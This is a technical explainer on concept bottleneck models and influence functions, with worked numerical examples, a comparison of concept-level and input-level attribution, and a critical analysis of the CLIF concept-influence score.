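# Concept-Level Influence in Concept Bottleneck Models

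## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is an influence function?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a short list of concepts that people named in advance, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Concept-level influence is the effect that one of these concepts has on the model or on a single prediction. Several ways of measuring it adapt the influence function, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one training example had more or less weight.

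### The model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), but researchers had built face and animal recognisers along these lines by 2009. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early systems. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could use the same design with little loss of accuracy.

An input $x$ goes into a concept predictor $g$, which returns one value for each concept. A label predictor $f$ takes those values and returns the answer:

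$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The label predictor $f$ receives information about $x$ only through the concept values, which makes the middle of the model a bottleneck. The predictor is usually linear, so that each concept has a readable weight.

Take a restaurant review and three concepts: food, service and noise. The model has to predict how many stars the reviewer gave. Each concept runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means good food, good service or a loud room, and the label predictor might be

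$$\text{stars} = 2 + 2 \cdot \text{food} + 1 \cdot \text{service} - 1 \cdot \text{noise}$$

A reviewer writes that the pasta was superb, that it was lovely of the waiter to visit the table once an hour, and that everyone had to shout over the music. A concept predictor that misses the sarcasm might return 0.9 for food, 0.8 for service and 0.9 for noise, leading the model to predict 3.7 stars. Anyone who compares these values with the review can see that the service score is wrong. A network that predicted stars directly from the text would not provide concept values to check.

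Training a CBM requires extra annotation. Each training example is a triple $(x, c, y)$, so somebody has to supply a label for each concept as well as the star rating for every review. Once trained, the model needs only the review. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-ray records, for which radiologists had graded 10 clinical features, and 11,788 bird photographs with labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same concept labels.

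There is more than one way to fit the two parts. In independent training each part learns from the human labels: $g$ learns to predict $c$ from $x$, and $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the true $c$. The label predictor then sees clean zeros and ones in training and receives values like 0.8 in use. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way but fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$. If $g$ regularly misreads sarcastic reviews, $f$ can learn to put less weight on service. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising the sum over the training set of

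$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

Here $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer (a number that grows as the answer gets worse), $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept losses. The model becomes an ordinary network as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, and training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

On the x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale, Koh and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the share of wrong species predictions was 24.0% (independent), 24.3% (sequential) and 19.9% (joint), against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not increase error on the x-rays, but it did on the birds. *Uncertainty-Aware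 Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual view that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict worse, because $f$ trains on true concepts and then has to work with predicted ones. The x-ray figures fit that view. The bird figures do not separate independent from sequential training, since the gap is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. In joint training, the loss on the answer also shapes $g$, so a concept value can pick up information that its name does not cover. This fault is known as leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that standard CBMs have no explicit mechanism to prevent it.

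Test-time intervention means replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the final prediction. In the review above, changing service from 0.8 to 0 lowers the prediction from 3.7 stars to 2.9. The intervention doesn't change the model, so the next sarcastic review can produce the same error, as Hu, Ren and colleagues point out in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

On the x-rays, intervening to correct just two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit also depends on how the model was trained. When Koh and colleagues corrected all 10 concepts, the independent model did best, presumably because its label predictor had trained on true concept values, while a joint model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01 got slightly worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly reports that the accuracy of some jointly trained CBMs dips partway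 through a series of corrections.

These results assume a corrector who is always right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) relaxes that assumption on a synthetic decision-support task. Without corrections, a standard CBM was right in 83.9% of cases. When at most one concept per case was corrected, accuracy rose to 95.2% with a perfect corrector, 89.8% with an expert corrector, and only 84.7% with a language model.

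In classification, the label predictor $f$ often receives each concept as a logit, the unbounded score that a network computes before converting it into a probability. "Set this concept to 1" has no obvious meaning on that scale. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they gave $f$ probabilities instead, interventions on the joint model worked better, but its error without any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Measuring what a concept does in a CBM therefore requires knowing which number represents the concept.

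An intervention also changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A CBM can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting the swelling value can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling in a real knee would not treat the arthritis.

### The influence function

An intervention changes a concept value while the model stays fixed. Influence functions estimate how the model would have turned out if its training data had been different.

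The term "influence function" comes from robust statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to judge how robust the estimator is to small changes in the data. For example, adding one billionaire to a sample changes the mean income a lot but the median very little, and the derivative measures this difference. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, applied an empirical version to regression, where a few unusual cases can dominate a fitted line, and tested it on data from a cloud-seeding experiment. Their book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), is the usual reference for the formula below. Datasets at the time were tiny; the 1980 paper worked with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

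Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to modern machine learning. In one example, they trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 features. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed the influence of every training patient on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

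The derivation takes a few lines. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters of the model and $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Assume that $R$ is smooth and strictly convex, which makes it a bowl with a single lowest point. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and refit:

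$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term gives $H \, d\hat\theta_\epsilon / d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The second term leaves $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for the derivative gives

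$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

That is how the parameters move. To learn what the movement does to the loss on a test example, multiply by the gradient of the test loss, as the chain rule requires:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each training example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the estimated change in the test loss is $-I/n$. We can compute this estimate from the already trained model without refitting it, which is why the method is useful when there are thousands of training examples.

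The gradient of the training example gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and little influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the resistance of the other data, so a pull moves the parameters far if moving them in that direction barely changes the loss on the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang showed that the inverse Hessian matters by training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and measuring each training example's influence on a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. With it, many of the 7s were harmful, because their shapes were so unlike the test image that they made the classifier less likely to recognize it as a 7.

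### Signs

A positive $I$ means that extra weight on the training example raises the test loss, so the example is harmful and deleting it should lower the test loss. A negative $I$ means the example is helpful.

The sign convention varies. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the influence score as minus the derivative, so an example that supports the prediction has a positive score. Koh and Liang also plot $-I$ in some of their figures. The meaning of the sign also depends on the quantity being tracked. Koh and Liang track the loss, but if one tracks the model's score for an answer, a positive influence means that the example made the answer more likely.

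Conventions also differ in scale. Hu and colleagues, who apply influence functions to CBMs, sum the training losses without dividing by $n$, so deletion corresponds to $\epsilon = -1$ and the Hessian is $n$ times larger. The estimated effect of deleting an example is the same under either convention, but the raw influence scores differ, so comparing them across papers requires checking which convention each paper uses.

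### An example with three points

Suppose a label predictor has one concept $c$, one weight $w$ and no intercept, so that it predicts $y = wc$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - wc)^2$. The training set consists of the points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$. The first two lie on the line $y = c$ and the third lies far above it. Least squares gives

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643$$

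The model predicts 3.286 for the test point $(2,2)$, and the test loss is 0.827. How much of that loss is due to the third training point?

The gradient of the loss at a point is $-c(y - wc)$, which for the third point, $(3,6)$, is $-45/14$, or about $-3.214$. The Hessian is the average of $c^2$ over the training set, $14/3$. Extra weight on the third point therefore moves $w$ at a rate of $(3/14)(45/14) \approx 0.689$. Multiplying this rate by the gradient of the test loss, $18/7 \approx 2.571$, gives $I \approx 1.771$, which is positive, so the third point is harmful. Deleting it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, so the estimated fall in test loss is $1.771/3 \approx 0.590$.

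With a problem this small one can check by refitting. Without the third point the line passes exactly through the other two, $w$ becomes 1, and the test loss drops to zero. The true fall is the whole 0.827. The same calculation for each training point gives:

| Deleted training point | Estimated change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.118 | +0.132 |
| (2, 2) | +0.472 | +0.793 |
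| (3, 6) | −0.590 | −0.827 |

All three signs are right, and so is the order of the points from most harmful to most helpful, but the sizes are all too small.

The shortfall comes mainly from the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the training loss with all three points included, even the one being removed. Each point contributes $c^2$ to the curvature, so $(3,6)$ supplies 9 of the 14 units. Removing it makes the training loss much flatter, so the minimum moves much further than the formula predicts. The actual change in $w$ is $-0.643$, while the estimate is $-0.230$, too small by a factor of $14/5$. A smaller error partly offsets this one. The formula treats the test loss as linear in $w$, but the true test loss levels off as $w$ approaches 1, so a shift of $-0.230$ would lower it by only 0.485, rather than the 0.590 given by the linear approximation.

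The estimate can also overshoot, as it does when we add a second copy of $(3,6)$. A first-order estimate has the same size whether a point is added or removed, so the predicted rise is again 0.590. The true rise is 0.398 because the extra point increases the curvature of the loss.

A single example seldom accounts for 9/14 of the curvature in a real dataset. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, then deleted influential images one at a time and refitted the model. The estimated changes in loss were close to the true ones. The gap between estimated and true changes returns when an edit changes much of the training set at once.

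### Neural networks

The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, but a neural network's loss does not have this shape. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before it converges. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature, in which case it has no inverse, and even directions of negative curvature.

The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so that one inverts $H + \lambda I$ instead of $H$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight in joint training. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the plain inverse multiplies the gradient by 10,000, so a barely noticeable quirk of one example can outweigh everything else. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor falls to 99, while the factors for directions with strong curvature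 hardly change. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes in loss over the 100 most influential training images.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, cite several later studies that found influence functions inaccurate at predicting the effect of refitting modern networks. They interpret the damped formula more modestly, as approximating the effect of the extra example when the parameters and outputs must stay close to those of the trained model. They also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. Their estimates match the local effect of the extra example well, but they leave open whether this is the effect a user cares about.

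The Hessian is also very large. For a network with ten million parameters it has $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse with a vector, and software can multiply the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without storing the matrix. The method of conjugate gradients uses these products to find $H^{-1}v$, which is the $t$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2} t^\top H t - v^\top t$. It improves its guess in steps, each of which needs one product $Ht$. Setting $v$ to the test gradient saves computation, because the same solution can be used for every training example, with one dot product for each.

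Every step of conjugate gradients runs through the whole training set. Koh and Liang found it much faster to use a method that samples a few examples per step, though it may still take thousands of steps. For larger models, researchers have used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces these step-by-step methods with an approximate curvature matrix that is easy to invert. EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these matrices has about 1,000 rows, while the layer's full curvature matrix would have about a million. The eigenvalue correction then re-measures the curvature along each of the approximation's main directions, and damping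 adds $\lambda$ to each of these values. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Where they could compare it with the sampling method, it was about as accurate and orders of magnitude faster.

The linear label predictor that Koh and colleagues trained on the birds has a convex loss and 22,400 weights (112 concepts times 200 species), not counting the intercepts, so the derivation applies to it almost as written, with a little damping. The CBM's concept predictor is a deep network, so it needs the approximations. Hu and colleagues use damping and EK-FAC for this reason. When they edit a concept predictor, they have to apply the influence function a second time, to the label predictor, because every change in $g$ alters the inputs $f$ learned from.

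## How does influence assigned to a concept differ from influence assigned to an input?

People usually contrast concept-level influence with input-level influence, but "input" can mean either a training example, such as a review the model learned from, or the review it is rating now. Influence functions score training examples by estimating the effect of refitting the model. Scoring the current review divides the model's rating among the review's words, without changing the model.

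*CLIF* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Concept-Level Influence Functions, a method for CBMs that work on text. The paper contrasts its concept scores with scores for training examples, which it also computes, and with scores for input features. It presents the concept scores as a step beyond LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring the features of a single input.

### Scoring the words of one review

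LIME makes many copies of a review, each with some of the words deleted, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the first model's output from which words are present. The score for a word such as "superb" is its coefficient in the linear model.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the word "superb" to different subsets of the other words, records how much the output changes, and takes a weighted average of the changes. The number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so in practice SHAP approximates the average.

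Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $x'$ that carries no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, adding up the gradients of the output $F$ on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In a text model, each $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent a word, because there is no derivative with respect to the word itself. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

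The three methods can disagree about the same prediction. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat them all as simple approximations of the model near one input. They trace the differences to how each method defines "near" and measures its approximation's error.

Scores for training examples use much the same techniques, which makes the two meanings of "input" easy to confuse. Data Shapley, for example, also adds one item to many subsets and averages the changes, but its items are training examples. This requires training a new model for each subset, whereas a subset of words needs only one more prediction from the same model. Zhang and colleagues also describe a third kind of attribution, to internal components such as neurons. A concept in a CBM is such a component, except that people chose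 its meaning before training.

### Which part of which training image?

The two kinds of input score can be combined. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ask which regions of which training images are most responsible for a prediction on a test image. They first score each training image by the cosine between two gradients:

$$S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta),\; \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}, \hat\theta)\big)$$

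A positive cosine means that a small training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image, so high scores mark helpful examples and low scores mark harmful ones. The method then differentiates $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. The cosine takes less compute than an influence function because it needs no inverse Hessian, but it does not estimate the effect of refitting.

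Koh and Liang had already derived a pixel-level influence function that includes the inverse Hessian, and used it to design small changes to training images that corrupt a model. They also mentioned its use for explanation in a single sentence but did not pursue it, although Bacha and George write that Koh and Liang did not recognise this use.

A small regression shows what the combination adds. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and every training point has $x_2 = 0$ except $(0, 2)$, where $y = 2$. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) predicts 0.8 for the test point $(0, 1)$ when the penalty is set to 1. A score for training examples assigns all of the 0.8 to the point $(0, 2)$, while Bacha and George's decomposition assigns it to that point's second coordinate.

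The maps for photographs depend on the test image. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog. In another case, the model mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian, and the other showed a dog and a sheep, with the map concentrated on the dog.

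Bacha and George also ran a numerical test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They held out a tenth of the training images, trained a network on the rest, and found the 20 most helpful of those held-out images for each of 50 test images. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the others with the dataset average, and took one more training step on the result. With 20% of the pixels kept, the test loss fell by 0.078 on average, but with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was indistinguishable from zero.

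They describe this test as retraining, but it is a single training step from an already trained network, on images that the network had never used. The test supports using the maps to predict how further training on those pixels would change the network. It is weaker evidence about which pixels shaped the network during its original training.

In the most useful experiment for this comparison, every training image of a sheep had a red square added in the corner, while the images of cows were unchanged. The network learned to use the square, and then often classified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting important regions of an input, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. It could not highlight the square, because the test image did not contain one. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the pixel maps for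 those images highlighted the square.

These maps are still made of pixels, and a person has to look at one and recognise a red square or a dog. Bacha and George say their long-term aim is human-readable concepts.

### Paths through the concepts

In a CBM the concepts lie between the input and the answer, so the chain rule splits the effect of an input feature $x_i$ into one path for each concept $c_j$:

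$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial c_j} \, \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor is the concept sensitivity. If the label predictor is linear, this is the concept's weight $w_j$, which is the same for every review. The second factor comes from the concept predictor and varies from review to review. With a linear label predictor, the split also holds for changes of any size. If an edit to the review changes each concept $j$ by $\Delta c_j$, the answer changes by exactly $\sum_j w_j \Delta c_j$.

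Suppose a model that predicts restaurant ratings gives food quality a weight of +0.8 and noise a weight of −0.5, and a reviewer writes that the place is "packed every night". Crowds suggest good food but also a loud room, so the phrase raises predicted food quality by 0.5 and predicted noise by 0.8. It adds $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ stars through food quality and subtracts $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ stars through noise.

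Deleting the phrase would leave the prediction unchanged, so its total effect is zero, and zero is the correct input-feature attribution. But the phrase does raise the value of the noise concept. If someone who knows that the room is quiet cancels that rise by hand, the prediction goes up by 0.4 stars.

Now let the review also mention "superb pasta", which raises food by 0.4 and does not affect noise, and assume that the effects of the two phrases add up. The effects in stars, compared with a review that has neither phrase, are:

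| Phrase | Through food | Through noise | Total for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb pasta" | +0.32 | 0 | +0.32 |
| "packed every night" | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| **Total for the concept** | +0.72 | −0.40 | +0.32 |

Input-feature attribution gives the last column, and concept attribution gives the last row. Each adds up to 0.32, but positive and negative contributions can cancel within the totals in either one. If the reviewer also complains about soggy chips, and this lowers food by 0.9, the total for food becomes zero even though three phrases affected it.

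Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, worked out the individual cells for neural networks in general. Their measure, conductance, applies the chain rule inside the integral of integrated gradients:

$$\text{Cond}_{i}^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial c_j} \, \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Summing the scores for each pair of input $i$ and unit $j$ over the units of a layer gives the integrated-gradients score of input $i$, and summing them over the inputs gives a score for unit $j$. If everything after the units is linear, a unit's score is its weight times the change in its value from the baseline. For "packed every night", this gives the same +0.4 and −0.4.

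The integral matters when a value levels off. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example of a network that doubles its input, $y = 2x$, and then caps the result at 1. (The paper has $\max(y, 1)$ for the cap, but the example only works with $\min(y, 1)$.) At $x = 1$, $y$ is 2, so the gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is zero even though the whole output came through $y$. Conductance also counts the gradients below the cap and gives $y$ a score of 1. A concept predictor can also level off. After a reviewer has complained about noise four times, predicted noise may be 0.99, and its derivative with respect to any one complaint is close to zero.

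Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off one filter (a group of related units) at a time in an image classifier and measured the drop in the class score. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with a simpler measure, the gradient times the unit's value. They point out that this test favours the simpler measure because switching off a single filter closely resembles taking a gradient.

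### Seven quantities called influence

Other quantities in this literature involve refitting the model. Hu and colleagues estimate how a CBM would have turned out if trained without one of its concepts, or with one wrong concept label corrected. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps these edits and adds a way to estimate the effect of new training examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates which training data strengthen or weaken a concept inside a language model.

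The table sets these beside the quantities above. In the rows marked "yes", researchers usually estimate the refitted model with an influence function.

| Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed | Refitted? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-example influence | The weight of one training example | The other examples and the test input | Yes | Which past data shaped this answer? |
| Input-feature attribution | Words or pixels of one input | The model | No | Which parts of this input moved the answer? |
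| Concept sensitivity | One concept value, very slightly | The model and the other concept values | No | How fast does the answer change with this concept? |
| Test-time intervention | One predicted concept value, replaced by hand | The model and the other concept values | No | What is the answer with this value corrected? |
| Concept-removal influence | The presence of one concept in the model and all training data | The inputs, the answers and the other concept labels | Yes | How would the model have turned out without this concept? |
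| Concept-label influence | The label of one concept on one training example | All other training data | Yes | How much did this labelling error matter? |
| Influence of training data on a concept | The weight of one training example | The other examples and the concept in question | Yes | Which past data shaped this concept? |

CLIF's concept score does not fit any single row, because it multiplies a concept sensitivity by a term built like an influence function.

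Test-time intervention and concept-label influence are easy to confuse because both involve correcting a concept. Changing a predicted service score by hand corrects the star rating of only one review. If an annotator gave a sarcastic training review a high service label, correcting that label and refitting the model can change the service scores of every later review. Hu and colleagues suggest linking the two by adding corrected inputs to the training data when a model keeps making the same error on new inputs.

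### What each level leaves out

A high influence score for a training example identifies a whole review but not which part of it mattered. The influence of the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data was easy to interpret because they had their age in common. Long restaurant reviews may have no such obvious common feature.

Input-feature attribution has trouble with absences, as the red square showed. Concept-level attribution handles them better, provided that the absent concept is on the model's list. If a review never mentions noise, there is no word to which an input-level method could assign the effect of noise, but the CBM still computes a noise value. With a weight of −0.5, changing that value from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by half a star. Similarly, if a CBM for sheep and cows had included "red square" as a concept, the misclassified sheep would have had a low value for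 it, and the weight would have shown that this counted against "sheep".

Concept-level scores cannot represent anything missing from the model's concept list. Suppose the list contains food, service and noise but not price, and a reviewer writes "great value". The phrase can affect the prediction only through the three listed concepts. If it changes none of them, the model cannot use it. If it raises the food value by 0.2, and this raises the predicted rating by 0.16 stars, the concept-level score attributes those 0.16 stars to food. The score correctly describes the effect of the value labelled "food", but the reviewer did not mention the food. This is called leakage, and it cannot be detected from the concept scores alone. An input-level score would at least identify the phrase that changed the prediction.

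One possible remedy is a direct connection from the input to the answer, which Koh and colleagues call a side channel. It adds a term to the chain rule that doesn't involve any concept, so the concept scores no longer account for the whole prediction. Interventions also become harder to interpret, because the side channel may carry its own information about noise. Changing the noise value by hand would then remove only part of the effect of noise.

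An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests how much a feature missing from the concept list can matter. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and shuffling the pairings for the test. A standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the CBMs misidentified 48.2% to 49.6%. The CBMs probably did better because species on different backgrounds share attributes such as wing colour, which makes the background a poor clue to any single attribute.

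The CBMs still got 6.9% to 7.2% of the concept values wrong, about twice the rate on the ordinary photographs. Pasted birds may be harder to recognise, but the concept predictors had probably also learned to use the background. The 112 concepts describe only the bird, so a concept-level score would have to assign a mistake caused by the background to an attribute such as wing colour or beak shape. Detecting the background's influence would require computing $\partial c_j / \partial x_i$ with respect to the pixels for the concept that was wrong.

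## How does the CLIF method calculate the influence of a concept?

Sun and colleagues want to measure how much a change in a named concept, such as service, changes a CBM's output. Their concept score is the concept sensitivity multiplied by the self-influence of the review, which is large for reviews that are unusual or hard for the model. Self-influence is the same for every concept in a review, so for a given output CLIF ranks the concepts in the same order as sensitivity alone would.

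### From a review to a rating

A language model first turns the review into a list of numbers, $x$. Sun and colleagues try five language models in this role: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, and two newer models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B. A concept layer converts $x$ into concept values, and a linear label predictor converts those into scores for the possible ratings:

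$$c = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 c + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are intercepts, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. The main dataset, CEBaB, consists of restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars, so $\hat{y}$ contains five raw scores. The model predicts the rating with the highest score. Sun and colleagues count 13 concepts, so $W_2$ has 65 weights. The food concept, for example, has one weight for each of the five scores.

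This design comes from *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Bo and colleagues, 2023). In image models, researchers had made a bottleneck by shrinking one of the network's own layers to one unit per concept. A language model's representation of a text has far more dimensions than there are concepts. Tan and colleagues expected shrinking to damage this representation, so they added a separate concept layer. Their $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, which keeps each concept value between 0 and 1. They found that joint training worked best for language models, with a weight of 0.5 on the concept loss. Sun and colleagues use the same weight.

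CLIF scores training examples with Koh and Liang's formula, using a Hessian summed over the training set. Sun and colleagues say they handle the inverse Hessian with conjugate gradients, but they mention "stochastic approximation" instead when describing their experiments.

### The concept score

For concept $j$ and a review $z$ with its true rating, the score is

$$I_{\text{concept}}(c_j, z) = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial c_j} \; \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

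The first factor is the concept sensitivity. If $\hat{y}$ is one raw score, the sensitivity is the concept's weight for that score. The rest of the formula is the review's self-influence, $S(z)$, which is its influence on its own loss without the usual minus sign. With a summed Hessian, $S(z)$ estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if we deleted that example and refitted the model. In the earlier regression with three points, the test point $(2,2)$ was also in the training set, so its self-influence was the estimated rise of 0.472 in its loss after deletion.

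What makes self-influence large is easiest to see in logistic regression with two classes. There, the formula given by Koh and Liang reduces to

$$S(z) = (1 - p)^2 \; x^\top H^{-1} x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $x$ is the list of inputs to the regression. The second part is large when the inputs are an unusual combination. The first part is 0.01 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.81 when it gives it only 0.1. If two reviews have equally unusual inputs, the one that the model gets badly wrong therefore has 81 times the self-influence.

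Suppose the weights for the output are +0.8 for food and −0.5 for noise, and compare a review whose self-influence is 2 with one whose self-influence is 10:

| Review | Self-influence | CLIF score for food | CLIF score for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Hard | 10 | +8.0 | −5.0 |

Ignoring the sign, food scores 1.6 times as much as noise in both reviews, because the self-influence cancels out of the ratio. This would hold with any number of concepts and any positive self-influence.

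The size of the score also can't be used to answer Sun and colleagues' question. Raising the food value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.08 in either review, but food's score is five times higher in the hard one. If the model fits a review perfectly, the gradient of the loss is zero, and so is every concept score, even if the rating depended entirely on the food. The scale is also partly a convention, because averaging the Hessian over the 1,755 training reviews in CEBaB, instead of summing it, would multiply every score by 1,755 without changing the model.

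Tan and colleagues used a simpler measure, the concept's value times its weight. If a review has a food value of 0.2 and a noise value of 0.9, food contributes $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and noise contributes $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$. Noise ranks first in this review, but food would rank first in a review of a quiet restaurant with good food. These contributions and the intercept add up to the output. CLIF's score doesn't include the concept's value, so with a linear output it ranks food first in both reviews.

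### When averaging changes the ranking

Ranking concepts over a whole dataset requires combining the scores from many reviews. As long as the output is the same raw score for every review, a concept's average CLIF score is its weight times the average self-influence, and the concepts still rank in the order of their weights.

This changes if the output differs between reviews. Sun and colleagues do not specify which of the five outputs they differentiate. One natural choice is the score of the rating that the model predicts. Suppose it predicts five stars for the easy review above and one star for the hard one, and that the one-star score has weights of −0.4 for food and +0.6 for noise. Averaging over the two reviews gives:

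| Concept | Weight for five stars | Weight for one star | Average sensitivity | Average CLIF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.20 | −1.2 |
| Noise | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.05 | +2.5 |

Food ranks first by average sensitivity, but noise ranks first by average CLIF score because CLIF gives the one-star review five times the weight of the other review. Averaging absolute values produces the same two rankings, with average sensitivities of 0.60 for food and 0.55 for noise, and average CLIF scores of 2.8 for food and 3.5 for noise.

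Using probabilities instead of raw scores can have the same effect. A softmax, the standard way of converting raw scores into probabilities, makes the sensitivity of the probability of rating $a$

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial c_j} = p_a \Big( W_{aj} - \sum_b p_b W_{bj} \Big)$$

where $W_{aj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for rating $a$. This depends on the probabilities, so it varies from review to review. With only two possible ratings, it equals $p_a p_b (W_{aj} - W_{bj})$, and the concepts still have the same order in every review. With three or more, the order can change.

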